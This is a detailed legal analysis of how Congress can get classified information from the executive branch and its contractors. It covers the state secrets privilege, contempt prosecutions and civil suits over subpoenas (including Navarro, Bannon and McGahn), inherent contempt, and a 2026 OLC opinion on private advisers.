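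Lower courts have also dismissed cases under *Reynolds* when the secrets were too central for the case to proceed without them, as Elsea and Liu describe. Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen, alleged that the CIA had flown him to Afghanistan and that his captors there had beaten him. A federal appeals court threw out his suit in 2007. In 2010, another threw out a suit by five men against Jeppesen Dataplan, a company that allegedly planned flights for the same CIA program. The government was not a defendant in the second case but intervened to claim the privilege, as it could in a lawsuit against an AI contractor. A dismissal would not stop a committee from demanding the same records, but it would remove one way for the facts to become public.

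The Supreme Court's two most recent decisions, both from March 2022, also favored the government. Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantanamo Bay, wanted to question two former CIA contractors about his treatment at a secret prison, for use by prosecutors in Poland. The European Court of Human Rights and a former Polish president had already said that Poland hosted such a prison. In *United States v. Zubaydah*, the Court held that the location could still be a state secret because the US government had never confirmed it, and that if these contractors confirmed it, that would amount to the CIA doing so. Six justices voted to dismiss his request. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, writing of the dismissal that "we should not pretend it will safeguard any secret." Justice Elena Kagan would have let Zubaydah ask about his treatment without mentioning the location.

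*FBI v. Fazaga* concerned the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which requires judges to examine certain surveillance records in private when someone challenges the legality of the surveillance. Muslim men in California who accused the FBI of spying on them argued that this requirement replaced the state secrets privilege. The Court unanimously disagreed, largely because the statute did not mention the privilege. The justices did not decide whether Congress could abolish the privilege, but any law meant to limit it now needs to be explicit.

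### Outside court

None of these cases involved a congressional subpoena. The Supreme Court wrote in *General Dynamics* that *Reynolds* "was about the admission of evidence," and a committee hearing is not a trial. Law professor Heidi Kitrosser told congressional staff in July 2025 that people often confuse the state secrets privilege with executive privilege, according to Brookings' *Executive Privilege and State Secrets Doctrine*.

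| | State secrets privilege | National security component of executive privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Lawsuits | Mainly disputes with Congress |
| Who invokes it | Head of the department that controls the information | The President |
| Who rules on it | A judge | Often nobody, unless the dispute reaches a court |
| Can need overcome it? | No, once a judge accepts the claim | Yes, by the executive branch's own account in 1988, but no court has set the standard |
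| Legal basis | Judge-made law, perhaps with constitutional roots | The President's constitutional powers |

The confusion helps the executive branch. An official who tells a committee that something is a "state secret" invokes nothing that applies to the hearing, but he may seem to be invoking an absolute protection that the Supreme Court has approved. A cabinet secretary's signature would be enough to claim the state secrets privilege in a lawsuit, but it is not a formal assertion of executive privilege.

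### If the dispute reaches a judge

Suppose the House sues an agency to enforce a subpoena, though whether it can do so is disputed. The Justice Department could have the agency's head file a claim under *Reynolds* and argue that an order to produce the documents is the kind of forced disclosure the privilege prevents. If the judge agreed, the House's need for the documents would no longer count. This would give the executive branch stronger protection than its own lawyers have usually claimed outside court.

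The House would probably answer that the documents are not evidence in its case. The widows wanted the accident report to prove negligence, but the House would be suing to obtain the documents themselves. To prove that its subpoena is valid, it can usually rely on its rules, the committee's vote and the subject of the inquiry, all of which are public. The judge could also order the documents delivered to a secure committee room, which would keep secret material out of the court's files.

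A broader argument is that Congress is not an ordinary litigant, because it has its own constitutional powers over the armed forces and spending and routinely receives classified information. For example, the Senate Intelligence Committee used the CIA's own files to study the program that held Zubaydah, while he could not question two contractors about his own treatment. The committee got those files by bargaining, so its access is not a precedent for a legal right, but the executive branch plainly did not regard showing secrets to senators as equivalent to revealing them in a lawsuit.

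The closest judicial support for Congress is *United States v. AT&T*, in which the appeals court distinguished *Reynolds* as a case about private plaintiffs. The court's sampling procedure would have made little sense if a claim of military secrecy automatically ended the dispute.

The executive branch has two serious replies. The first is that the privilege has "a firm foundation in the Constitution" as well as in the law of evidence, as the appeals court said in El-Masri's case. A judge who accepted that might think the President's interest in secrecy is the same whoever is asking. The second is that a judge could reasonably worry about issuing an order whose conditions he could not fully enforce. A court can punish a private party's lawyer for leaking sealed evidence, but the Speech or Debate Clause would protect a member of Congress who read the same evidence aloud on the House floor.

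Given these arguments, a careful judge would probably first decide any issues that don't require seeing the secrets, such as whether the House had authorized the subpoena. The judge might then ask for a classified affidavit and, if it left doubts, read some of the documents under seal. *Reynolds* supports this approach when the party seeking the documents has a strong need for them, and it is hard to call a House of Congress's need "dubious" when it is investigating a program it funds.

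Congress could still lose after a sealed review. In *Molerio v. FBI* (1984), a man claimed that the FBI had refused to hire him because of his father's politics. The appeals court in Washington privately read the FBI's explanation, found it secret and lawful, and ended the case. Judges also vary widely in how closely they examine secrecy claims. In 2020 a magistrate judge in New York accepted Attorney General William Barr's word that FBI files about Saudi Arabia and the September 11 attacks had to stay secret, although the victims' families doubted that Barr had personally reviewed them.

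The judge could separate the secrets from the rest through redactions or summaries. The government often objects that an enemy can piece together harmless details to uncover a secret, which lawyers call the mosaic theory. This is sometimes true, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold a document from members of Congress who would read it in a secure room.

The worst result for Congress would be a dismissal on the model of *General Dynamics*, which left the parties where they stood. In a suit against an agency, that would favor the executive branch because it has the documents.

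### How far judges should defer

In 2008, amid the argument over deference, Senators Edward Kennedy, Arlen Specter and Patrick Leahy proposed the State Secrets Protection Act. The Senate Judiciary Committee endorsed it in a report citing research that had found four reported cases in which the government invoked the privilege between *Reynolds* and the 1976 election, and 51 rulings on it between 1977 and 2001. Judges had insisted on reading the documents in fewer than a third of the reported cases. The committee feared that officials could use the privilege to hide lawbreaking. Law professor Robert Chesney disputed part of this history, arguing that George W. Bush's administration had used the privilege in much the same way as its predecessors.

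Eight Republican senators dissented. They argued that a department head has expertise, intelligence and staff that no trial judge can match, and that a judge may not see why an apparently trivial fact matters. They wanted judges to keep giving the executive branch "utmost deference," a phrase many courts already used. They considered existing law flexible enough and cited a 2006 wiretapping case in which a judge read the classified material privately and rejected the government's claim. Grossman objected in *The State Secret Protection Act Is Not Like the Classified Information Procedures* that the reformers assumed judges were as qualified as intelligence specialists to decide what to disclose.

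A judge has good reason to defer to an intelligence agency's prediction of what an enemy could do with a fact, but much less reason to accept its description of a document he can read himself. The widows lost on the question of what a document contained, although anyone who read the accident report could see without military expertise that it did not describe the electronic equipment. In *Zubaydah* the Supreme Court avoided any general statement about how much deference judges owe.

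### The reform bills

The 2008 bill would have required judges to read the disputed evidence, give the government's claim "substantial weight," and order an unclassified substitute where possible. It would have barred them from dismissing a case at the outset because of the privilege, but the government could still have withheld real secrets. Fisher wanted Congress to add that the privilege may not shield illegal activity.

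The bill never became law. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2009, and the House Judiciary Committee approved its version that November by 18 votes to 12, according to wtfvote.us' *State Secret Protection Act of 2009* (2009). By then Attorney General Eric Holder had issued a policy that required his approval for each claim and forbade using the privilege to hide wrongdoing or embarrassment. That policy met some of the critics' demands, but the executive branch was still reviewing its own claims.

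Representative Jerrold Nadler, a New York Democrat, kept trying to pass a bill limiting the privilege. The House of Representatives' *State Secrets Protection Act* (2013) had two Republican co-sponsors. His 2016 bill, apparently the last version, died in committee, according to LegiScan's *State Secrets Protection Act* (2016). Donald Trump's administration has since invoked the privilege in lawsuits over its use of the Alien Enemies Act. Democrats could revive the bill in January 2027, but Trump could veto it.

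These bills were written for private plaintiffs like El-Masri and might not help Congress much in its own lawsuits. The 2016 version defined a protected secret by the harm that *public* disclosure would do, and it barred courts from releasing anything that met the definition. Government lawyers could cite that language against a committee that had asked only for a closed briefing. If Congress wants to keep the privilege out of subpoena disputes, the simplest way would be to enact a sentence like the one that protects its access in the Freedom of Information Act. After *Fazaga*, that sentence would have to name the state secrets privilege.

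## What happens to an official who defies a subpoena?

An official who defies a congressional subpoena on the President's orders will probably suffer no legal penalty, and Congress will probably get part of what it wanted two or more years later. Congress can refer the official for prosecution, but the Justice Department decides whether to bring charges. Congress can also sue, although the courts have not settled whether the House can bring such a case. Either chamber can arrest the official itself, but neither has arrested anyone since the 1930s. Officials without a President's support are much more likely to be punished, and two of Donald Trump's former aides went to prison in 2024 for defying subpoenas.

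### Criminal contempt

In 1857, Congress made it a crime to defy its subpoenas. The current statute applies to anyone who "willfully makes default" on a subpoena from either chamber or refuses to answer a pertinent question. The offense is a misdemeanor, but a conviction carries a jail term of one to twelve months.

If the full House or Senate votes to hold an official in contempt, the Speaker of the House or the Senate's presiding officer sends the case to a U.S. attorney, whose "duty" under the statute is to take it to a grand jury. The President's allies can defeat the contempt vote if they control the chamber. If it passes, the prosecutor who receives the case works for the President. In *Congressional Subpoenas*, Martin (2026) considers this route largely ineffective when the executive branch sides with the witness.

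The U.S. attorney in Washington did not take the House's contempt case against Anne Gorsuch, Reagan's head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), to a grand jury. An OLC opinion by Theodore Olson, dated May 30, 1984, gave the legal argument for not prosecuting. Olson argued that prosecutors keep their usual discretion despite the word "duty" in the contempt statute, and that Congress had not meant the statute to cover an official who carries out a President's claim of privilege. He thought the Constitution would forbid such a prosecution even if Congress had meant to allow it, because the threat of jail would discourage Presidents from claiming privilege and officials from carrying out those claims.

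The constitutional argument has some force. An official with a subpoena from Congress and a contrary order from the President cannot obey both, and it seems harsh to settle a dispute between two branches by jailing a subordinate. But Olson reassured Congress that it could sue for the documents instead, and the Justice Department has since argued repeatedly that courts may not hear such suits. If the department is right both that the official cannot be prosecuted and that Congress cannot sue, no court would rule on a President's refusal unless he wanted one to.

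Administrations of both parties have followed Olson's opinion. The Justice Department declined to prosecute former White House Counsel Harriet Miers in 2008, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross in 2019, and three attorneys general while they headed the department: Eric Holder in 2012, William Barr in 2019, and Merrick Garland in 2024.

The opinion does not protect officials for whom the President has not claimed privilege. Rita Lavelle, who had run the EPA's toxic waste program, ignored a House subpoena in 1983, soon after Reagan fired her. Reagan did not claim privilege on her behalf, the House voted 413 to 0 to hold her in contempt, and the Justice Department prosecuted her. A jury acquitted her of contempt, but another later convicted her of lying to Congress.

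An official who refuses in 2027 could also be prosecuted by a new President's Justice Department in 2029 if it abandoned Olson's opinion or found that it did not apply, since federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges. An official who had followed written advice from OLC would have a reasonable defense, because courts are reluctant to convict people for doing what the government told them was legal. Trump has also promised pre-emptive pardons for staff and allies he thinks Democrats will unfairly target, according to *White House requires signoff before staffers testify to Congress* (Caputo, 2026). A pardon would protect an official from prosecution only for refusals made before it was granted.

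### The prosecutions of Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro

Bannon, a former White House strategist, and Navarro, a former trade adviser, defied the House committee investigating the January 6 attack on the Capitol. Joe Biden was President by then and did not support their refusals. Juries convicted each man on two counts of contempt, and each served four months in prison.

Trump's Justice Department has been trying to get Bannon's conviction thrown out. It asked to dismiss the case in February 2026, and in April the Supreme Court vacated the appeals court ruling against Bannon and sent the case back. In August the trial judge, Carl Nichols, declined to dismiss it because prosecutors had not explained their reasons, as local rules require, according to ABC News' *Judge declines to dismiss Steve Bannon's criminal contempt conviction* (2026). Nichols, a Trump appointee, allowed prosecutors to ask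 again, and they did so on November 5, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ moves to wipe out MAGA ally's contempt conviction* (2026).

Navarro's case has produced more case law. In 2022 a committee lawyer emailed Navarro to ask whether he would accept a subpoena by email and whether he had a lawyer. He replied three minutes later, before seeing the subpoena: "Yes. No counsel. Executive privilege." The committee offered to consider his privilege claims question by question and pointed out that he had already discussed much of the subject in a book and on a podcast. Biden's lawyers told him a privilege claim was not justified. Navarro handed over nothing and did not appear for his deposition.

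At a hearing before his trial, Navarro testified that Trump had made the privilege claim "very clear" in a three-minute phone call. He had no document to prove it. When a different committee subpoenaed Navarro earlier, Trump's lawyers put the claim in writing and Trump announced it publicly. One of those lawyers, Justin Clark, also sent letters for other former aides subpoenaed by the January 6 committee, but not for Navarro.

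Clark's letters may have mattered a lot. The House also held Mark Meadows and Dan Scavino in contempt. Both were former aides who had such letters, and the Justice Department declined to prosecute either man. But unlike Navarro, both had also negotiated with the committee, and Meadows had given it thousands of messages before he stopped cooperating.

### What the appeals court decided in July 2026

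The D.C. Circuit upheld Navarro's conviction on July 21, 2026, in *United States v. Navarro* (2026), an opinion by Judge Patricia Millett. The Justice Department had withdrawn its brief defending the conviction but had not asked the court to dismiss the case, so the judges heard argument only from Navarro's lawyer.

The three judges held that only a President, or someone the President has designated, can invoke executive privilege. They reasoned that the privilege exists to help the President do his job, so an adviser has no privilege of his own. If courts accepted a claim from an adviser alone, they might enforce a privilege that the President did not want to claim. The D.C. Circuit had left this question open since 1977.

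The trial judge had gone further, requiring the President to give the matter some personal consideration and the President or his designee to do something affirmative to make the claim. Millett did not decide whether the law requires either, because Navarro had failed the basic test. So it is unclear whether a President could authorize his White House Counsel to claim privilege over any subpoena that arrived, without considering each one himself. Navarro had conceded that a claim must be specific to a subpoena, so the court did not have to decide that either.

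Under *Navarro*, an official who defies a subpoena because the President *might* want to claim privilege later has no privilege to rely on. Millett was writing about presidential communications and the claimed immunity of White House advisers, but her reasoning that the privilege belongs to the Presidency seems to cover military secrets too. She also stressed that Congress and Biden's administration had agreed about Navarro, so the court was not resolving a conflict between the branches. The case would be much harder if a sitting President backed the official.

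Navarro also argued that he had honestly believed Trump had invoked the privilege, so his failure to comply was not "willful." The court held that a deliberate failure to comply is enough, even if the witness sincerely thinks it is lawful. The Supreme Court had taken this view in 1929, when it upheld the conviction of Harry Sinclair, an oil magnate who had refused on his lawyer's advice to answer a Senate committee's questions. It took the same view in 1950 in the case of Helen Bryan, who thought a House committee had no constitutional right to her organization's records.

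This rule is strict because a witness often cannot get a court to rule on a subpoena before deciding whether to obey it. Some judges are uneasy about it. When the D.C. Circuit (2025) refused to rehear Bannon's appeal, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that any overbreadth in the statute "is something that only the Supreme Court can fix." The Court may get the chance to do so, because Navarro has asked it to review his conviction (Deese, 2026, *Peter Navarro asks Supreme Court to review contempt-of-Congress conviction*).

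For now, an agency official who ignores a subpoena cannot defend himself by showing that he sincerely believed classification alone entitled him to do so. The Justice Department can still decline to charge him.

### Civil suits

A civil enforcement suit does not require a prosecutor. If a judge orders an official to comply with the subpoena and the official still refuses, the judge can fine or jail the official for contempt of court.

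Since 1978, a statute has let the Senate sue to enforce its subpoenas, but it exempts executive branch officials who refuse in their official capacity because of a governmental privilege or objection that the executive branch has authorized. It does cover officials who refuse for personal reasons, such as the right against self-incrimination. The exemption does not mention the President, so an agency head's approval of the objection might be enough. The Senate could try to sue an exempt official under the general law that lets federal courts hear constitutional disputes, but it does not appear to have tested that since 1978.

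The House has no such statute, so it has had to rely on the general law. The Justice Department has objected that the House lacks standing, meaning that it has not suffered the kind of injury a court can remedy. It has also objected that the House lacks a cause of action, meaning that no law gives it the right to sue. The courts dealt with these objections in three long cases.

After George W. Bush's administration dismissed nine U.S. attorneys, the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Harriet Miers. Bush claimed privilege and directed her not to appear, and the committee sued. In July 2008 Judge John Bates, a Bush appointee, ruled that the committee had standing and that its constitutional power to investigate implied a right to sue. He ordered Miers to appear but allowed her to claim privilege in response to particular questions. The D.C. Circuit put his order on hold that October, noting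 that the House's term would end before the courts could finish the case. Miers gave a closed interview in June 2009, under an agreement the two sides reached after Barack Obama took office.

The second case concerned the Justice Department's internal documents about Operation Fast and Furious. In September 2013 Judge Amy Berman Jackson rejected the department's argument that courts should leave such disputes to Congress and the executive branch. She ordered the department to produce the documents in January 2016. She based the order on the department's earlier publication of much of their content in a report by its inspector general, and avoided weighing the committee's need against the claim of privilege. The department complied that April, and the two sides argued until 2019 over what was left.

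The third case went furthest on the right to sue. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House Counsel, about events described in Robert Mueller's report, and Trump told him not to appear. Judge Ketanji Brown Jackson ordered McGahn to testify in November 2019, and the appeals court then took the case through several reversals:

- On February 28, 2020, a panel ruled two to one that the committee had no standing.
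- On August 7, 2020, the full court reversed that ruling by seven to two, holding that the denial of information to which a committee is entitled is a real injury.
- On August 31, 2020, the panel ruled two to one that the committee had no cause of action, noting that Congress had given the Senate a right to sue but had left out the House.
- On October 15, 2020, the full court agreed to rehear that question, which set aside the panel's decision.

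The court never answered the question, because the parties reached an agreement in May 2021, after Biden had become President. McGahn testified behind closed doors the next month, on limited subjects.

| | Miers | Holder | McGahn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | June 13, 2007 | October 12, 2011 | April 22, 2019 |
| House or committee sued | March 10, 2008 | August 13, 2012 | August 7, 2019 |
| Trial judge ordered compliance | July 31, 2008 | January 19, 2016 | November 25, 2019 |
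| Compliance | June 15, 2009: closed interview | April 8, 2016: documents | June 4, 2021: closed interview |
| Time from subpoena to compliance | 733 days | 1,640 days | 774 days |

The House won before the trial judge in all three cases but still waited more than two years. Miers and McGahn talked only after the President who had blocked their testimony left office. If a subpoena issued in mid-January 2027 took as long as McGahn's, the testimony would come in late February 2029, a month after Trump's term ends. A case about classified documents could well take longer, since none of these three required a judge to examine military secrets.

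Congress caused some of the delay itself. The committees waited nine months after issuing their subpoenas to sue in the Miers case and ten months in the Holder case. The House moved faster in the McGahn case, suing in under four months, but the appeals then took up the time it had saved.

The full court's ruling on standing is still good law in Washington, and Millett cited the decision in 2026. Courts there have not settled whether the House has a cause of action, although the trial judges in all three cases thought it did. Congress could settle that question with a short statute, though Trump could veto it. The House passed such a statute in December 2021 as part of a larger bill, but the Senate never voted on it.

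### The claimed immunity of presidential advisers

Miers and McGahn both relied on OLC's claim that a President's immediate advisers are immune from subpoenas for testimony. That immunity would go well beyond executive privilege, which lets a witness refuse particular questions, because advisers could ignore the subpoena altogether.

OLC has held this view since 1971, when William Rehnquist, later Chief Justice, wrote that Congress could not compel the appearance of people who regularly meet with the President. OLC argues that Congress cannot summon the President, because he heads an equal branch, and that his closest aides act as extensions of him. If committees could summon these aides at will, they could take up the aides' time and pressure them into revealing the President's confidences.

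White House aides do hear confidential information, but the weakness in the argument for immunity is that they can protect it by appearing and declining to answer. Judge Bates emphasized this in 2008. He also relied on a 1982 Supreme Court decision that presidential aides do not have absolute immunity from lawsuits for damages, since it would be odd to give them more protection from a committee's questions than from liability. Judge Jackson, who wrote that "Presidents are not kings," agreed with him in 2019.

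The 1982 decision left open the possibility of absolute immunity for aides who work on national security or foreign policy, and Bates noted that Miers's testimony involved neither. A national security adviser would therefore have a better argument than Miers did. Jackson thought that an aide's work on national security made no difference, but the outcome of McGahn's case did not depend on that point.

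The D.C. Circuit has never decided whether the immunity exists. In Navarro's case it assumed so for the sake of argument, and Millett wrote, "No court has ever recognized this privilege." OLC accepts some limits. The immunity covers only an adviser's official duties, and the Justice Department told a court in 2022 that a former adviser has only a qualified form of it when a former President tells him not to testify. It also covers only the President's immediate advisers. Cabinet secretaries testify regularly, and the head of a program in the Defense or Energy Department would have no plausible claim to it.

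### Inherent contempt

Each chamber can also punish a witness without help from a prosecutor or a judge. The Supreme Court first approved this power, known as inherent contempt, in *Anderson v. Dunn* (1821). John Anderson had offered a congressman $500 for help with some claims against the government. The House had its sergeant-at-arms, Thomas Dunn, arrest him, and the Speaker reprimanded him. Anderson sued Dunn for assault and false imprisonment and lost. The Court reasoned that without this power the House would be open to "every indignity and interruption." But it limited the House to "the least possible power adequate to the end proposed" and said any imprisonment must end when the House adjourns.

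*Jurney v. MacCracken* (1935) extended the contempt power to punishment for past conduct. A Senate committee investigating airmail contracts had subpoenaed papers held by William MacCracken, a lawyer, whose clients then removed them from his files. MacCracken argued that the Senate could detain people only to make them do something, and that there was nothing left for him to do. The Court disagreed and also held that the 1857 criminal statute had not replaced the chambers' own power. MacCracken's sentence was ten days in jail.

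Neither chamber has jailed a witness since. Trials on the floor took up days of Congress's time, and the criminal statute allowed longer sentences with less work for Congress. The officers who held witnesses could also be sued. In 1881 the Supreme Court let a man sue the sergeant-at-arms after the House had jailed him for 45 days, because the House had been investigating a private matter outside its authority.

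Congress has some history of using this power against executive officials, but it is not encouraging. In 1916 the House arrested H. Snowden Marshall, the U.S. attorney in Manhattan, for sending a subcommittee an insulting letter. The Supreme Court freed him because the insult did not obstruct the House's work. The Court did not suggest that his office protected him, but no court has ruled on the arrest of an official who was carrying out a President's claim of privilege. Olson thought the argument in his 1984 opinion also applied to such an arrest.

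Arresting a cabinet secretary would be hard in practice. The sergeant-at-arms might have to take the secretary from armed federal bodyguards, and Judge Bates warned in the Miers case that such a confrontation would be unseemly. The main advantage of an arrest is speed. A detained official would immediately ask a judge for release, which is how Mally Daugherty's case reached the courts. The judge would then have to decide within days or weeks whether the refusal was lawful, and the House would not need a cause of action because the official would be suing.

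Because arrest looks so drastic, several members have proposed fines instead. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a resolution in 2020 that would have let the House fine defiant witnesses up to $100,000. In July 2024 Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, forced a vote on fining Garland $10,000 a day until he handed over the recording of an interview with Biden. A few Republicans joined the opposition, and the House rejected the measure, 210 to 204.

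A fine fits the instruction in *Anderson* to use the least power that will work, and it would avoid a physical confrontation with an official's bodyguards. But it would be hard to collect. Neither chamber appears to have fined an outside witness in this way, and the executive branch, which pays its officials' salaries, would be unlikely to deduct the money. The House would probably have to sue for payment, which would bring the same delays as a civil suit to enforce the subpoena. A fine might still be worth trying, because a debt that grows by $10,000 a day would worry most officials even if they expected to win.

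### Permission to testify

The White House has prepared for January by trying to control who appears before Congress. On November 16, 2026, White House Counsel Will Scharf told all executive branch agencies to get approval from his office and the Office of Legislative Affairs "before any agency personnel may agree to appear before any congressional committee." According to CBS News' *Hegseth limits Pentagon officials' interactions with Congress*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already required approval for nearly all of the Pentagon's contacts with Congress, with an exception for its inspector general.

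A White House official told Caputo that the process would respect "reasonable requests" but not "baseless political attempts" to slow the administration down. The week before, Scharf had written to Representative Robert Garcia, the incoming chair of the House Oversight Committee, warning him to keep to legitimate inquiries. Scharf quoted the Supreme Court's statement that investigations conducted only to punish people are "indefensible." The quotation is accurate, but under *McGrain*, courts presume a legitimate purpose and do not leave that judgment to the White House Counsel.

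Scharf also dismissed Garcia's requests to preserve documents on the ground that Democrats were not yet in the majority and could not compel anyone, according to ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026). He was right about that, but the argument expires in January. (Trump has since given federal contractors a similar instruction.)

Agencies have long consulted the White House about sensitive testimony, and a President can reasonably want to know what his subordinates are telling Congress. Such coordination is not improper in itself. The instruction concerns whether officials may *agree* to appear, so it applies most naturally to invitations. But if an official defies a subpoena because nobody approved the appearance, the missing approval is not a claim of privilege under *Navarro*. Scharf could perhaps claim privilege if Trump had designated him to do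 so, but a general rule about approvals does not show that Trump has.

OLC has another argument for why such an official need not appear. In April 2019 the House Oversight Committee subpoenaed John Gore of the Justice Department and Carl Kline, who had run the White House office that handled security clearances. The rule for their depositions let them bring their own lawyers but excluded lawyers for their agencies. Gore had already answered some questions about the census in a voluntary interview with a department lawyer present. The committee offered to let government lawyers wait in another room, where the witnesses could consult them during breaks.

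OLC advised that this was not enough, and neither man appeared for his deposition. The Justice Department's *Attempted Exclusion of Agency Counsel from Congressional Depositions of Agency Employees* (2019) explains that a witness's own lawyer works for the witness and has no duty to protect the President's secrets. OLC concluded that subpoenas excluding agency lawyers were invalid and therefore unenforceable in civil or criminal cases. No court has adopted this view. The committee replied that the Constitution lets each chamber make its own rules.

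The committee could have tested the opinion by pursuing contempt against Kline. Instead it accepted a voluntary interview on May 1, with a White House lawyer present. Kline answered some questions and declined others on the lawyer's instructions. A committee that wants to question the staff of a classified program in 2027 could avoid this dispute by allowing an agency lawyer to attend, but employees may then be less willing to criticize the agency. Excluding the lawyer would give the administration a legal reason, however doubtful, to keep the witness away.

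## Can Congress get the secrets from companies and contractors?

Congress has a stronger legal claim to secrets held by a company than to those held by an agency. A company has no executive privilege of its own, and it cannot defeat a subpoena by citing a promise of secrecy. But under an executive order that Donald Trump signed on November 20, 2026, federal contractors can lose their government work if they give Congress material that the White House or an agency considers privileged.

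### Why committees ask companies

Committees have long sought records from businesses that deal with federal officials because private parties generally lack the constitutional privileges an agency can raise, according to Just Security's *What OLC’s Latest Opinion Means for Congressional Oversight of the Private Sector* (2026). A company may also be more willing than an agency to cooperate, as AT&T was when Congress sought the FBI's letters.

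Both parties investigate contractors. In *Government Contractors Face Unique Risks Amid Growing Congressional Scrutiny*, Kelner (2026) wrote in July that the Republican majority's priorities had driven most recent inquiries, and he expected the trend to continue whoever won the midterms. Democrats were already planning their own investigations. According to Executive Functions, they expected the White House to resist and thought investigating companies would be "more fruitful than directly confronting" it. Their possible targets included security firms working for the Department of Homeland Security and traders involved in the government's sale of Venezuelan oil.

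These investigations usually begin with broad document requests and then move to subpoenas. Lawyers at Jenner & Block warn contractors to expect demands for contracts, internal communications, decision memoranda and legal opinions. They also say the armed services committees "historically have not been a major threat" to contractors. That is a problem for anyone who wants to investigate a secret weapons program, because those committees know the most about them.

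### Secrecy agreements, clearances and contract terms

Contractor employees who need classified information sign the same nondisclosure agreement as government employees, promising not to give secrets to anyone unauthorized. If they break it, the government can revoke their clearances or take them to court. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without the agency's review.

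Under the government's industrial security rules, a company may share classified information only with people who have the right clearance and a need to know. A standard Defense Department contract clause also forbids contractors to release unclassified information about their work to outsiders without the contracting officer's written approval.

A secrecy agreement or a contract clause is not a legal defense to a subpoena. If it were, anyone could escape a congressional inquiry by signing an agreement in advance. In *Trump v. Mazars*, the Supreme Court observed that people who receive congressional subpoenas keep certain privileges, such as those covering communications with a lawyer and government communications protected by executive privilege, but it did not mention confidentiality agreements. According to LexBlog, Congress maintains that common-law privileges do not bind it, and each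 committee decides which ones to honor. Since a committee may refuse to honor even attorney-client privilege, it is unlikely to excuse a witness because of a contract.

The standard agreement for classified information also states, as Congress requires, that it does not change anyone's existing rights and obligations concerning communications to Congress. Executive branch lawyers would reply that those obligations include the need-to-know rule. They may be right, but the agreement would then give no reason to refuse beyond the rule itself.

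Classification is a more serious obstacle, because disclosing a secret to the wrong person can be a crime. The Espionage Act punishes people who willfully give national defense information to anyone "not entitled to receive it," and it has no exception for Congress. A separate statute on codes and intercepted communications permits disclosure to a congressional committee "upon lawful demand." The executive branch could argue that Congress knew how to write such an exception and did so only there. Congress could answer that a committee with a valid subpoena is "entitled" to the information. Congress's argument seems better when the committee has arranged a closed session and staff with security clearances, but a company's lawyers would be reluctant to risk their client's prosecution by relying on it.

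A careful company would therefore tell the agency about the subpoena before handing over anything classified. If the agency objected, the company would need to know whether the President was claiming executive privilege, since its own promises of secrecy would not excuse it from complying.

### The August 2026 opinion on private advisers

On August 10, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) addressed one kind of privilege claim over private parties' communications. The White House Counsel had asked, without naming an adviser or a subject, whether the President could protect his exchanges with advisers outside the executive branch. OLC said he could, and it defined "private advisers" to include anyone he consults outside that branch, even state officials and employees of Congress or the courts.

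OLC set three conditions:

1. The communication must relate to an official presidential decision. Conversations about the President's personal affairs do not qualify.
2. It must involve or reflect communications with the President or his direct advisers. Material from an outsider counts only if one of them solicited and received it.
3. It must have been confidential from the start, and the President must have kept it so. If he posts part of a conversation on social media, he loses the privilege over that part but keeps it over the rest.

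In *United States v. Nixon*, the Supreme Court reasoned that people who expect their remarks to become public may put appearances and their own interests ahead of candor. Building on that reasoning, OLC argued that outsiders need confidentiality even more than officials do. An official has taken an oath and is already publicly associated with the President, who can order department heads to give written opinions. A business executive has no such ties and may fear that unpopular advice will hurt the business.

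OLC supported this with examples of presidents who took advice from people outside government. Andrew Jackson relied on an informal "Kitchen Cabinet" that included friends who held no office, and Lyndon Johnson consulted old friends about Vietnam. In 1895, when the Treasury was short of gold, Grover Cleveland took J.P. Morgan's suggestion that the government buy gold and pay for it in bonds.

These examples show that Presidents have always wanted outside advice, but not that anyone thought Congress had no right to ask about it. Morgan is an especially awkward example because he led the bankers who then sold the government the gold. Congress has an obvious reason to examine advice from someone who stands to profit from it.

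The reasoning from *Nixon* also has a gap. The Court's point about candor explains why confidentiality is useful, but many useful confidences have no constitutional protection. OLC needed a decision applying the privilege to a private adviser and had none. It relied on *In re Sealed Case*, which did not consider private citizens, and on a 1993 ruling about Hillary Clinton's health care task force. In the 1993 case, the appeals court had to decide whether an open-meetings law covered the task force, and it warned that interfering with a President's ability to seek advice from private citizens would raise constitutional concerns. As Executive Functions pointed out, the court did not consider whether anyone could withhold such advice when subpoenaed.

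OLC also cited executive branch precedents, chiefly a 2007 opinion supporting George W. Bush's privilege claim over communications about the dismissal of U.S. attorneys. According to Executive Functions, most of the people outside the executive branch in that dispute were members of Congress, so it barely tested whether the privilege covers advice from businesses.

OLC cited the first *AT&T* decision when it addressed documents in a company's files. The citation is fair, because the court recognized that the government still had an interest in secrets held by a private company. But the FBI's letters in that case were operational requests for telephone lines, and the court never held that they were privileged.

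In its opinion, OLC did not apply its conditions to any actual conversation. It also declined to say what protects a private person's exchanges with White House officials when the President does not take part. Lawyers writing in Just Security thought this omission might become important, because many companies deal with senior staff and never with the President.

Citing *Nixon*, OLC asserted in one sentence of the opinion that executive privilege provides "absolute protection" for military, diplomatic and sensitive national security secrets. For classified programs, that sentence matters more than anything OLC wrote about advisers. The Court in *Nixon* did not hold that, and the claim conflicts with OLC's 1988 opinion and the 1977 *AT&T* decision, which OLC quoted only on the value of compromise. OLC did not need the claim to reach its answer, but it is a good indication of what government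 lawyers will argue if a committee subpoenas a weapons contractor.

### How critics responded

The harshest published criticism came from the newsletter Executive Functions, which accused OLC of exaggerating the law and doubted that the opinion would be useful. It argued that neither party in Congress gives weight to what a President's lawyers write about privilege. It also argued that courts sometimes respect a long-standing executive practice, but Presidents have no such practice of claiming privilege for private citizens. The newsletter added that OLC had lost its credibility with outsiders because of the administration's demands for loyalty from government lawyers.

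The analysis in Just Security was milder. It described the opinion as a fuller statement of an argument that administrations of both parties had made before, and predicted that it would give companies another tool for bargaining with committees. It also stressed how much the conditions exclude. A company that lobbies for a license or a contract is seeking a private benefit, so it would have trouble presenting itself as an adviser. Someone the White House asked for expert views on policy would have a better claim.

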